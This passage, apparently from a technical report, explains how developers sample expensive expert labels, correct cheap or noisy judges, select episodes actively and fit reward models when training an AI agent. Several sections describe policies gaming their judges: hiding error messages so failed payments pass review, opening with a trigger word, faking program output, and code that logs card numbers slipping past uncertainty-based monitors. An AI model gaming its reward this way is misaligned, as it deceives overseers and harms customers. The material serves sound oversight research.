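Judges often make one kind of mistake more than the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic judges, gives a more general formula for the shrinkage, which is one minus the share of bad answers that the judge passes, minus the share of good answers that it fails. A developer who knows both shares can also correct the rewards. For example, if a judge passes 30% of bad episodes and fails 10% of good ones, counting a pass as 1.17 and a fail as −0.5 gives good episodes an average reward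 of about 1 and bad ones an average of about 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, built corrections for known error rates and found that these improved the training of reasoning models under both artificial and real judging errors.

### Why systematic errors reverse the answer

These calculations fail if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if its probability depends on nothing about the task or the answer except whether the answer is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger only systematic errors, by producing answers with that property.

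Suppose that the software agent sometimes writes careful code, and 60% of those changes are good. At other times it writes code that hides error messages, so that a failed payment looks like a successful one, and only 50% of those changes are good. The quick reviewer judges the careful code correctly, but when code hides errors, it passes all of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones. It therefore passes 60% of the careful changes and 70% of the changes that hide errors.

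If the agent uses both habits equally often, the reviewer is wrong in only 10% of cases, half the error rate in the earlier comparison. But with 50,000 of these labels, the developer will almost certainly prefer the worse habit, because the 10-point gap is about 24 times its standard error. Buying more labels makes this mistake even more likely. With the expert's 500 labels, which have a 2% random error rate, the developer picks the better habit about 98% of the time.

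Training then raises the reviewer's error rate, even though the reviewer itself doesn't change. Once the agent always hides errors, the reviewer is wrong in 20% of cases. The error rate the developer measured before training can therefore be much too low by the end.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested this by training two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A computer can check the answers perfectly, so the researchers could insert chosen errors into the reward and still measure the models' true performance. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. Rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting mark had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the mark.

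Passing wrong answers did more damage. When the judge accepted answers that were merely close, the share of wrong answers it passed rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, and the models stopped improving. When the judge passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and also stopped improving too early, although their arithmetic was mostly sound. When the word was "python" instead, true performance fell to nearly zero. The models had learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result.

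The judge's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors led to collapse, while another with a higher error rate led only to a plateau. These were artificial errors on a single arithmetic task, so we can't infer from them how often real judges cause a collapse. But the experiments show that a developer cannot choose a judge by its average accuracy alone. This applies to expensive judges too, since the policy may learn a bad habit if the expert's 2% of mistakes all favour it.

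### Experiments on quality and quantity

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off. They trained the language model Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no versions of standard reading and reasoning questions, using correct labels, weak labels, or both. The weak labels came from a much smaller model and cost a tenth as much. The table shows the best average accuracy they achieved by training on weak labels first and correct ones afterwards. The budget is the number of correct labels the money could have bought.

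| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | None |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a small budget, and a mixture of weak and correct labels worked best on a medium one. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels in the best mixture were weak, which split the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. On a large budget, buying only correct labels worked best, because the model could already learn most of what there was to learn from them.

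The number of labels needed depends heavily on the model. With 256 to 1,024 correct labels, Llama-3 70B learned to show most of its ability on a set of exam questions, but the 8B version did not reliably do so. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service allowed. Mallen and Belrose think the models already knew most of the answers and mainly needed to learn what the question was asking for. A policy that has to discover new behaviour will probably need more labels. A policy in reinforcement learning also seeks out cases that the weak judge gets wrong, which Mallen and Belrose's models could not do because they learned from a fixed set of questions.

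Later experiments with human preferences, in which a person picks the better of two answers, also found that adding more labels doesn't always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training a reward model on millions of such comparisons. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set improved the model almost not at all, while adding checked ones improved it steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human work over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.

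Cheap labels can still help when the budget for true labels is very small. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a simple classifier on 500 true labels, then used it to label more examples. Language models trained on the classifier's labels did better than models trained on 1,000 true labels but worse than models trained on 2,500, so the classifier made the 500 true labels as useful as two to five times as many.

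A developer can also get more information from each judgment. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the judge picks the best of several candidates instead of the better of two. According to its analysis, it is better to show the judge more candidates each time when human labels are scarce, and to use fewer candidates and more comparisons when labels are plentiful, as with an automatic judge. An expert who has spent half an hour understanding a coding request could rank four attempts at it in much less than four times the time it takes to review one.

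### Paying for both judges

A developer can have a cheap judge score every episode and the overseer score a random sample, then use the differences between their scores to correct the cheap judge's. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best sampling rate for this arrangement. The estimate for each episode is the cheap judge's score plus, if the overseer labelled the episode, the difference (overseer's score minus cheap judge's score) divided by p. This estimate is correct on average even if the cheap judge's errors are systematic. If the cheap judge scores every episode zero, the estimate reduces to the weighted reward from the start of this section.

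Let D be the average squared difference between the two judges' scores and V the variance of the overseer's scores. The sampling rate that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is:

p = √( (cost of cheap score / cost of overseer's label) × D / (V − D) )

For scores of 0 or 1, D is the share of episodes on which the judges disagree. If the correct score is 1 for half of the episodes, V is 0.25. The table uses the earlier prices of $2 and $200 and the same $100,000 budget, and assumes the expert's verdict is correct.

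| Cheap judge's error rate | Best p | Episodes scored | Expert labels | Typical error in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap judge | 100% | 500 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 20% | 2,381 | 476 | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 5% | 8,333 | 417 | 1.2 points |
| 1% | 2% | 16,441 | 336 | 0.7 points |

A cheap judge that is wrong 20% of the time hardly helps, and one that is wrong more than about 25% of the time is not worth paying for. Even when the cheap judge is wrong only 1% of the time, two-thirds of the money goes to the expert. Using the cheap judge alone would give a typical random error of only 0.2 points, but its systematic mistakes could shift the average by up to 20 points.

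The first price should include the cost of running an episode, since the developer pays that whether or not the overseer labels the episode. Without a useful cheap score, D is at least as large as V and the best p is 100%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the formula for measuring a system's average score, so for training it is only a starting point. It also needs a value for D, which the developer doesn't know until the overseer has labelled some episodes. If the policy learns to exploit the cheap judge, D will rise, and p should rise too.

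### Choosing p and noticing that it is too low

A developer can calculate the sampling rate needed to meet each of several requirements and use the highest one. Suppose the payment-page agent completes 70,000 episodes a week and the developer retrains it weekly.

1. **Limit the harm.** Suppose that each failure costs $5, and that the developer will accept $2,000 of harm before training can respond to a new kind of failure. That allows 400 failures. If the failure occurs in one episode in a thousand, about 70 of them happen during the week of latency. The other 330 can occur up to the first labelled one, so p must be at least 1/330, or 0.3%.
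2. **Make changes visible.** Suppose that the agent normally succeeds on 80% of requests and the developer wants to notice a fall to 75% within a week. For the fall to be twice the typical sampling error, the overseer has to label about 256 episodes a week, or 0.37%.
3. **Find out how many labels the policy needs.** The overseer labels every episode in a short pilot. The developer then trains separate copies of the policy on all of the labels and on random samples of 30%, 10% and 3% of them, and compares the results on new episodes. If performance levels off at the equivalent of 700 labels a week, p must be at least 1%.
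4. **Check the judge.** A more careful reviewer labels a random part of the sample again, so that the developer can look for patterns in the mistakes. This has to continue during training, because the policy may move towards the cases that the judge gets wrong.

The third requirement is the strictest here, so the developer would start at p = 1%. If each review takes an hour, this requires about 18 full-time experts. If that is too expensive, the developer can look for a cheaper judge without systematic errors, or run fewer episodes. Lowering p below what the pilot supports saves money on reviews but wastes more episodes.

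If p is too low, the result depends heavily on which episodes happen to be labeled. A developer can test for this by training twice with different coin flips. If the two policies behave very differently, the difference probably comes from which episodes were labeled. The developer can also raise p for a few weeks. If the policy then improves much faster per episode, it had too few labels before.

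Some training steps may also have no labels. With 256 episodes per step, this happens to 8% of steps at p = 1% and to 77% at p = 0.1%. At the lower rate, a single labelled episode carries a weight of 1,000, so one odd verdict can change the policy a lot. Collecting several labels before each update makes the steps steadier but increases latency.

The developer should also compare the two judges' averages over time. If the cheap judge's scores keep rising while the overseer's stay flat, the policy is probably exploiting the cheap judge. If the overseer's average is too noisy to tell whether it is flat, the sample is too small. Customer complaints are a later warning. If customers regularly report common kinds of failure before the overseer has seen an example, p is too low for the harm those failures cause. For failures that are both very rare and very harmful, no affordable p may be high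 enough.

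## Choosing the most useful episodes to label

If the reward model already scores 95 of every 100 software changes correctly, about 95 of every 100 reviews of randomly chosen changes only confirm its predictions. With active selection, the developer first runs the reward model on the unlabelled episodes and sends the overseer the ones whose labels should be most useful. Researchers define usefulness in several ways, which can select quite different episodes. In most of their experiments, the overseer compares two attempts instead of scoring one, but the same definitions work for both kinds of label.

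### Disagreement and information gain

The most common rule uses disagreement among several reward models:

1. Train the models on the same labels, but start each one from different random settings and show it the examples in a different order.
2. Have every model predict the overseer's verdict on each unlabelled episode.
3. Send the overseer the episodes on which the predictions vary most.
4. Retrain the models with the new labels and repeat.

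The models tend to agree where the labels settle the answer and to differ where each has filled a gap in its own way.

A second rule is to average the predictions and pick the episodes whose average is closest to 50%. This can waste labels on matters of taste. If equally good experts would split evenly over a change, the right prediction is 50%, and buying more labels won't change that.

Expected information gain avoids this problem by separating doubt about the verdict from doubt about which model is right:

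information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 0% or 100% has zero. The table applies the three rules to two reward models that each predict the chance that the expert will approve a change.

| Change | Model A | Model B | Variance of predictions | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
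|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Matter of taste | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mild disagreement | 60% | 40% | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Possible hidden risk | 99% | 80% | 0.009 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Sharp disagreement | 90% | 10% | 0.160 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All three rules would rank the last change highest, although the entropy rule would tie it with the matter of taste. The two changes above the last one show how disagreement and information gain differ. Their variances are almost equal, but labeling the possible hidden risk would provide nearly three times as much information. If the expert rejected it, that verdict would be strong evidence against model A, because it is 20 times as likely under model B. A verdict on the mild disagreement is only 1.5 times as likely under one model as under the other.

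### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians have a separate tradition of choosing measurements, called optimal experimental design. Suppose a reward model scores a change by adding up points for its features, and has to learn how many points each feature is worth. The overseer has labelled 90 changes to page layout and 10 to payment code. If each label is equally noisy, the variance of each estimate is proportional to one over the number of labels, which is 1/90 for layout and 1/10 for payments.

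A G-optimal design reduces the largest variance, so the next label goes to a payment change. A D-optimal design reduces the volume of uncertainty, which in this simple case means maximizing the product of the two label counts. Another payment label would raise the product from 900 to 990 and another layout label only to 910, so the next label again goes to a payment change. Real episodes mix many features, so one label improves several estimates at once.

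*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that both designs optimize the wrong objective. When an overseer compares two answers, the reward model mainly needs to learn which one is better. Suppose the difference in quality lies between 1 and 5 for one pair of answers, and between −0.5 and 1 for another. G-optimal design would label the first pair first because its interval is wider. But every value in that interval is positive, so the better answer is already known. The second interval contains zero, so a label for that pair could still settle which answer is better.

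Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − distance of the estimate from zero

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the overseer labels the second pair.

The saving can be large. Zhao and Jun consider d separate questions, all easy except one that is close to a tie, with a margin of ε. A rule based only on the width of the intervals labels all the questions about equally often until it settles the hard one, which takes about d/ε² labels. Their rule drops each question once it is settled and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 questions and a margin of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

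The paper also proves a guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm. With any chosen probability, this algorithm ranks every pair correctly after a number of labels that depends on how close the actual pairs are to ties, rather than on the worst case. The main term of this bound is at most 1.2 times the lower bound for any method if no answer wins more than about 88% of the time, but the ratio can grow to 19 if some answers win more than 99% of the time. The full guarantee also has further terms and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that quality is a weighted sum of fixed features and that no pair is exactly tied. A neural network that changes its features during training does not fit the first assumption.

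### Labels that can change a decision

The rules so far measure what the reward model would learn from a label, but the developer also cares about how the label would change the policy's behavior. Suppose the software agent can build payment pages in two ways. Method A is worth $60 a page. Method B is new and worth either $40 or $70, with equal probability. Without more information, B is worth $55 on average, so the agent should use A. If an expert's review revealed B's true value, the agent could switch to B in the good case and earn an average of $65, so the review is worth $5 a page. At a price of $200, the review pays for itself if customers want another 100 pages but not if they want only 20.

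If B is instead worth either $20 or $59, the uncertainty is greater, but the review is worth nothing because A is better in both cases.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) builds this trade-off into the learning problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward. Its goal is to maximise total reward minus an amount c for each reward it sees. Unseen rewards still count towards the total, so the agent cannot avoid a low reward by not looking at it. An ideal agent looks whenever the expected improvement in its later decisions is worth more than c.

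*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates the problem with two small environments. In both, the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it brings, and it has a choice at only one point. In Late Fork, the agent goes through a fixed series of steps and then chooses between two actions at the end. Its choice doesn't affect the rewards for the earlier steps, so only the labels at the fork are worth requesting. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and all the later rewards depend on it, so the agent should request labels everywhere.

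Suppose an agent must take ten unavoidable steps before choosing between two actions, and is equally unsure about all twelve rewards. A rule based on uncertainty would spread its labels evenly and use five-sixths of them on rewards that cannot affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game. An agent can find out which steps are unavoidable without labels, because it sees where its actions lead even when it does not see the reward. In some cases, it should therefore explore first and request labels later.

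Standard methods of exploration do not help with this choice. Optimism treats each uncertain option as if it were known to be as good as it could plausibly be. Thompson sampling picks one plausible version of the world at random and acts as if it were true. Under both methods, the agent acts as if it already knows the rewards, so asking for a label would only lose it c, and it never asks. An agent that learns the value of each action by trial and error has a similar problem, since taking an action and asking for a label always brings in c less than taking the same action without asking.

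Calculating the value of one label at a time can also underestimate it. Suppose method A succeeded in 60 of 100 reviewed cases and method B in 5 of 10. One more success would raise B's rate to 55%, still below A's 60%, so the next label cannot change the decision and seems worthless. But three successes in a row would raise it to 62%. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many labels the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. The agent keeps buying labels while the cost of that many is less than an adjustable constant times the expected loss from committing to the option that currently looks best. If a label costs $200, the constant is 1 and catching up would take three labels, the agent buys the next one only if the expected loss is more than $600.

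An exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. A choice between two options over 1,000 rounds involves on the order of a trillion possible states of knowledge. Schulze and Evans approximate the calculation by simulating possible futures. They first tried an existing algorithm, but it requested far too few labels. Its simulated agent did not act on what the labels revealed, so the labels looked useless. When they let the simulated agent learn from its labels, the algorithm came close to the best possible result on small problems. They also found obstacles to using it on large ones.

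For a fixed set of options, the best plan is to request labels for a while and then stop for good. If a label is not worth requesting now, it will not be worth requesting in the next round, because the agent will know no more and will have less time to use the answer. This conclusion does not cover a policy that is still changing, or one whose users keep bringing new kinds of request. Krueger and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees the reward immediately, whereas an expert may take days to review a software change. A developer can still apply the idea roughly by asking how training would differ if the expert approved the change rather than rejected it.

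### Evidence from recent experiments

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent tests, compared nine selection rules for training chat models. Thirty open-weight language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts. A group of small networks predicted the quality of each answer and how uncertain that prediction was. A selection rule then chose two of the 30 answers, and a large language model, standing in for a human judge, decided which was better. After each batch, the researchers retrained the small networks on all the verdicts so far.

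They used each finished dataset to train a chat model with eight billion parameters and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much five of the rules improved the benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1. Before this training, the chat model averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks, and the reward model scored 0.290.

| How the rule chose two answers | Gain for the chat model | Gain for the reward model |
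|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for the chat model. It was slightly better for the reward model, but the difference didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. The last two rules, both new, did far better. Chat models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, with at most about a sixth of the labels. The reduction in labels was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full original dataset.

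More than half of the chat model's advantage over random selection came from one benchmark, which tests how much people would like its answers. A much simpler rule beat both new rules on the chat model's average. It used no labels, but paired an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. It gave the chat model a gain of 0.137 but the reward model only 0.100, and it did much worse with other training algorithms.

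The experiment tested methods for choosing which two answers to compare for a given prompt, not for choosing which prompts to label. For the software agent, the equivalent is to make 30 attempts at every request and show the expert two of them. The 28 extra attempts add only 1.4% to the cost if reviewing one attempt costs as much as making 1,000, and 14% if it costs as much as making 100. A developer with many more requests than the expert can review still needs a way to choose among them.

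These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun, who recommend labelling pairs that are close to a tie, but the better rule depends on how the developer will use the labels. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and near-ties are the pairs it is most likely to get wrong. Melikidze and colleagues trained the chat model directly on the comparisons. A clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one gives that kind of training a less noisy signal than a narrow win between two good answers.

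Zhao and Jun tested their simpler algorithm on an existing set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They trained a linear scoring layer on top of a small, fixed language model, requesting labels in batches of 50. Across 50 runs, their rule predicted the preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little, while choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly and caught up later. The reward models trained with their rule also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, according to two other reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

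The advantage over random selection can also disappear when the underlying reward model is good. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, studied small reward models for 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. Training an ensemble of separate networks to measure their disagreement is slow, so they used one network and tracked uncertainty in only 200 directions along which its parameters could vary. They updated this estimate after each label without retraining on the earlier ones. The method ran about five times as fast as an ensemble.

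Each learner started with 8 labels and then chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000 comparisons. A computer produced the labels from the task's true reward, with some deliberate mistakes. The researchers compared information gain with random selection by measuring how well the reward models predicted new labels throughout learning.

| Way of estimating uncertainty | Average advantage of active selection | p-value |
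|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Approximation around one trained network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling over the last layer only | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| The new method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from active selection, but the new method still predicted the labels better overall. The new method did almost as well with random selection as with active selection, so its advantage came mainly from learning more from each label. Active selection no longer helped either of the two best methods when the researchers chose episodes by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had reported in 2017 that choosing by disagreement worsened performance on some of their tasks.

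Zhou and Biyik then used preference labels from a crowd of real people. No method learned to predict these labels well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them. The researchers suspect that people wanted different things, which their models could not represent because the models assumed a single set of preferences. An overseer team whose members apply different standards could cause the same problem. The selection rule would keep picking episodes that are uncertain because reviewers differ, and more labels would not resolve that uncertainty.

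Finally, Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all of these models. The policies performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models were clearly better than others at predicting labels. The networks were small and learned from fixed recordings of past behaviour, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it is a reason to judge a selection rule by the policy it produces as well as by the accuracy of the reward model.

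### The bias that selection creates

Active selection deliberately makes the labelled episodes unrepresentative. Suppose that the software agent completes 10,000 episodes and an automatic check flags 1,000 of them as suspicious. If 20% of the flagged episodes and 1% of the other 9,000 contain a failure, there are 200 + 90 = 290 failures, a true failure rate of 2.9%. An expert who labels 90 flagged episodes and 10 unflagged ones will find about 18 failures. A developer who treated that 18% as the agent's overall failure rate would think the agent failed about six times as often as it does.

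Inverse-probability weighting, which the last section applied to a single sampling rate, can correct the estimate. A flagged label represents 1,000/90 = 11.1 episodes and an unflagged one represents 9,000/10 = 900. On average, the calculation gives:

18 × 11.1 + 0.1 × 900 = 200 + 90 = 290 failures

The estimate is now right on average, but it can still be far off for any one sample. About 90% of the time, the ten unflagged episodes contain no failures, and the estimated rate is about 2%. If they contain one, the estimate is about 11%. The table compares ways of allocating 100 labels.

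| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Failures found, on average | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all episodes | | 2.9 | 1.7 points |
| 31 | 69 | 6.9 | 1.3 points |
| 50 | 50 | 10.5 | 1.4 points |
| 90 | 10 | 18.1 | 2.9 points |

The 90/10 split finds the most failures but gives a worse estimate than a purely random sample. The 31/69 split gives the most precise estimate. An even split is nearly as precise and finds over three times as many failures as random selection, so it is a sensible compromise if the developer wants both.

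The same weights apply in training. Without them, the reward model may become accurate on suspicious episodes at the expense of ordinary ones, because so few ordinary episodes are labeled. But with the 90/10 split, one unflagged label counts as much as 81 flagged ones, which makes training noisier. The developer can limit the weights by giving every episode a minimum chance of selection. If the expert labels a random 0.5% of all episodes, no weight exceeds 200.

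Weighting also requires that every episode has some chance of selection and that the developer knows that chance. Labelling only the 100 most uncertain episodes breaks this requirement because the others have no chance of selection, and no weight can make up for their missing labels.

A subtler bias appears when earlier verdicts determine which labels the developer buys next. Suppose a coding method succeeds half of the time. The developer buys one label, gives up on the method if it failed, and buys one more label if it succeeded. The recorded success rate is 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because the developer never checks whether an early failure was bad luck.

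This difficulty affects Zhao and Jun's guarantee, because the mathematical result they use to measure confidence does not hold if earlier answers influenced the choice of later questions. Their more elaborate algorithm therefore finishes by buying a fresh label for every comparison it chose in its main rounds, and trains the final reward model on the fresh labels alone. This restores the guarantee but roughly doubles the labeling cost of those rounds. In their experiments, they used a practical version that trained on all the labels collected so far.

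### Confident mistakes

Weighting can correct for choosing too many suspicious episodes, but it does not help the developer find failures that look ordinary. Suppose none of the labelled episodes contains a change that writes customers' card numbers to a log file. Five reward models might all give such a change a 95% chance of approval, because the code is tidy and the tests pass. An expert who knew what to look for would reject it every time. The variance and the information gain are zero, and the estimate is far from 50%, so every rule based on the reward models' uncertainty would skip the episode.

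Training can make this worse, because the high scores may lead the policy to write more changes of this kind. None of them triggers a label request, so the developer's records would show rising scores and falling uncertainty.

The reward models can share a blind spot because they share their training data, and often much more. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the networks that predicted quality all sat on top of the same frozen language model. If that model represents a safe change and an unsafe one identically, each network must give both the same score, and their agreement is no evidence that the score is right. Zhou and Biyik found that their method's predictions were relatively well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. But they measured this on small networks and say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as modern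 language models.

A random share of the labels protects against this because it does not depend on what the reward models predict. If the developer moves half of a 1% budget to active selection, only 0.5% of episodes are chosen at random. Active selection cannot detect confidently misjudged failures, so by the earlier formula an average of 199 of them would pass before the expert saw one, compared with 99 if the whole budget were random. If the developer drops the random share, the expert may never see one.

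The random labels also show whether the uncertainty estimates are good enough to use. Suppose 400 of the randomly selected episodes had a predicted approval rate of at least 95%. If those predictions are well calibrated, the expert should reject at most about 20 of the episodes. If the expert rejects 60, the reward models are confidently wrong too often for their uncertainty to guide selection. The developer can also split the randomly selected episodes into those with high and low disagreement between the reward models. If the models make mistakes about equally often in both groups, disagreement does not help find their mistakes, and the developer would do better to label at random.

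## Predicting the overseer's judgment on unlabelled episodes

When p = 1%, 99 of every 100 episodes have no score, however the developer chooses which ones to label. A reward model predicts the score that the overseer would have given each of them. The policy then trains mostly on predictions, so the developer needs to know how large the prediction errors are and how to handle them.

### Fitting the reward model

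If the overseer gives scores, fitting a reward model is an ordinary prediction problem. The model, usually a neural network, takes the record of an episode and outputs a predicted score, r̂. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of (r − r̂)², where r is the overseer's score.

Many people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. The Bradley–Terry model, which works much like the rating system for chess players, turns such comparisons into rewards. The reward model assigns a reward to each step of an attempt and adds these up, giving totals R_A and R_B for attempts A and B. The predicted chance that the overseer prefers A is:

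P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / ( e^(R_A) + e^(R_B) )

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the overseer's choice. If the totals are 3 for attempt A and 1 for attempt B, the model gives A an 88% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.13 if the overseer picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, so surprising verdicts change the model most. A tie counts as half a vote for each attempt.

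The overseer judges only whole attempts, but the model learns a reward for every step. If the overseer keeps preferring coding attempts that run the tests before handing in the work, the model can learn to reward running the tests. The policy then gets feedback on individual actions, which is easier to learn from than one verdict at the end.

The formula implies that mistakes are extremely rare when one attempt is much better than the other, but people also make mistakes on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in 2017 that the person answers at random 10% of the time. If the totals differ by 10, this reduces the loss for a single mistake from 10 to 3. The adjustment does not cover systematic bias. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that the model may infer preferences poorly if people depart from the formula in other ways.

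### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues combined this kind of reward model with reinforcement learning in a loop:

1. The policy acts and produces new episodes.
2. A person compares pairs of short clips from those episodes.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.
4. The policy trains to earn more predicted reward.

All four steps ran at the same time. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and most of the people judging them were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

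The researchers tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward function for each from the policy and used it only to measure performance. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the policy could have learned from either cue whether it had done well or badly.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons that a computer generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than robots trained on that reward directly. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to train on because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

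Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game and ran separate tests with computer-generated comparisons. With 3,300 computer-generated comparisons, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It nearly caught up on Seaquest and Qbert but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot without catching up. Training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer computer-generated ones. With human feedback, the policy never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

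In Atari, the comparisons covered 0.55% of the training steps, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps and a run has 50 million. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so cheaper labelling could have saved little more. However, those labels required only quick judgments. At the $150 per label assumed earlier for an expert's review, 5,500 labels would cost $825,000. The experiments show that a reward model trained on a small number of labels can provide rewards throughout a long training run, but they don't show how many labels it would need to learn an expert's judgment of software.

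### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using computer-generated comparisons.

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Collect labels only at the start of training | Poor performance and sometimes bizarre behaviour |
| Compare single moments instead of clips (robots only) | Many more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Learn from scores instead of comparisons | Much worse on the robot tasks, no consistent difference on Atari |
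| Select clips at random instead of by disagreement | Better on some tasks |
| Use one reward model instead of three, with random selection | No separate conclusion |
| Remove one of the safeguards against overfitting | No separate conclusion |

Collecting labels only at the start clearly hurt training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not contain, and the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. In the main experiments, the researchers collected many labels early and gradually fewer later. For Atari, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence.

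Scores probably did badly on the robot tasks because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. This problem did not arise in Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign. They had chosen comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. A developer whose expert already scores software changes on a fixed scale has less reason to switch to comparisons.

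Active selection did worse than random selection on some tasks, even though the method generated ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three reward models disagreed most. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, continued this work on nine games with up to 6,800 labels. They found that selecting clips by disagreement did not improve on random selection and slowed updates to the reward model, so they selected them at random.

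### Correcting the predictions with the labels

In these experiments, the policy trained on the reward model's predictions as they stood. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of episode, the policy learns to produce more of them. With random selection, the developer can remove this bias with the correction that Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues applied to a cheap judge, treating the reward model as the judge. Let Z be 1 if the overseer labels the episode and 0 if not:

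corrected reward = r̂ + (Z/p) × (r − r̂)

The corrected reward is r̂ + (Z/p)(r − r̂), where r̂ is the predicted reward, r is the overseer's reward, and Z is 1 if the episode is labelled and 0 if it isn't. An unlabelled episode therefore keeps its predicted reward. Because each episode is labelled with probability p, Z/p averages 1, and the corrected reward averages r̂ + (r − r̂) = r.

To find the noise, take one episode and write d for its error, r − r̂. Only Z is random. Its variance is p(1 − p), so the corrected reward varies by:

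(d²/p²) × p(1 − p) = d² × (1 − p)/p

Averaging this over all episodes and adding the variance of the true scores gives the total:

variance = Var(r) + ((1 − p)/p) × E[(r − r̂)²]

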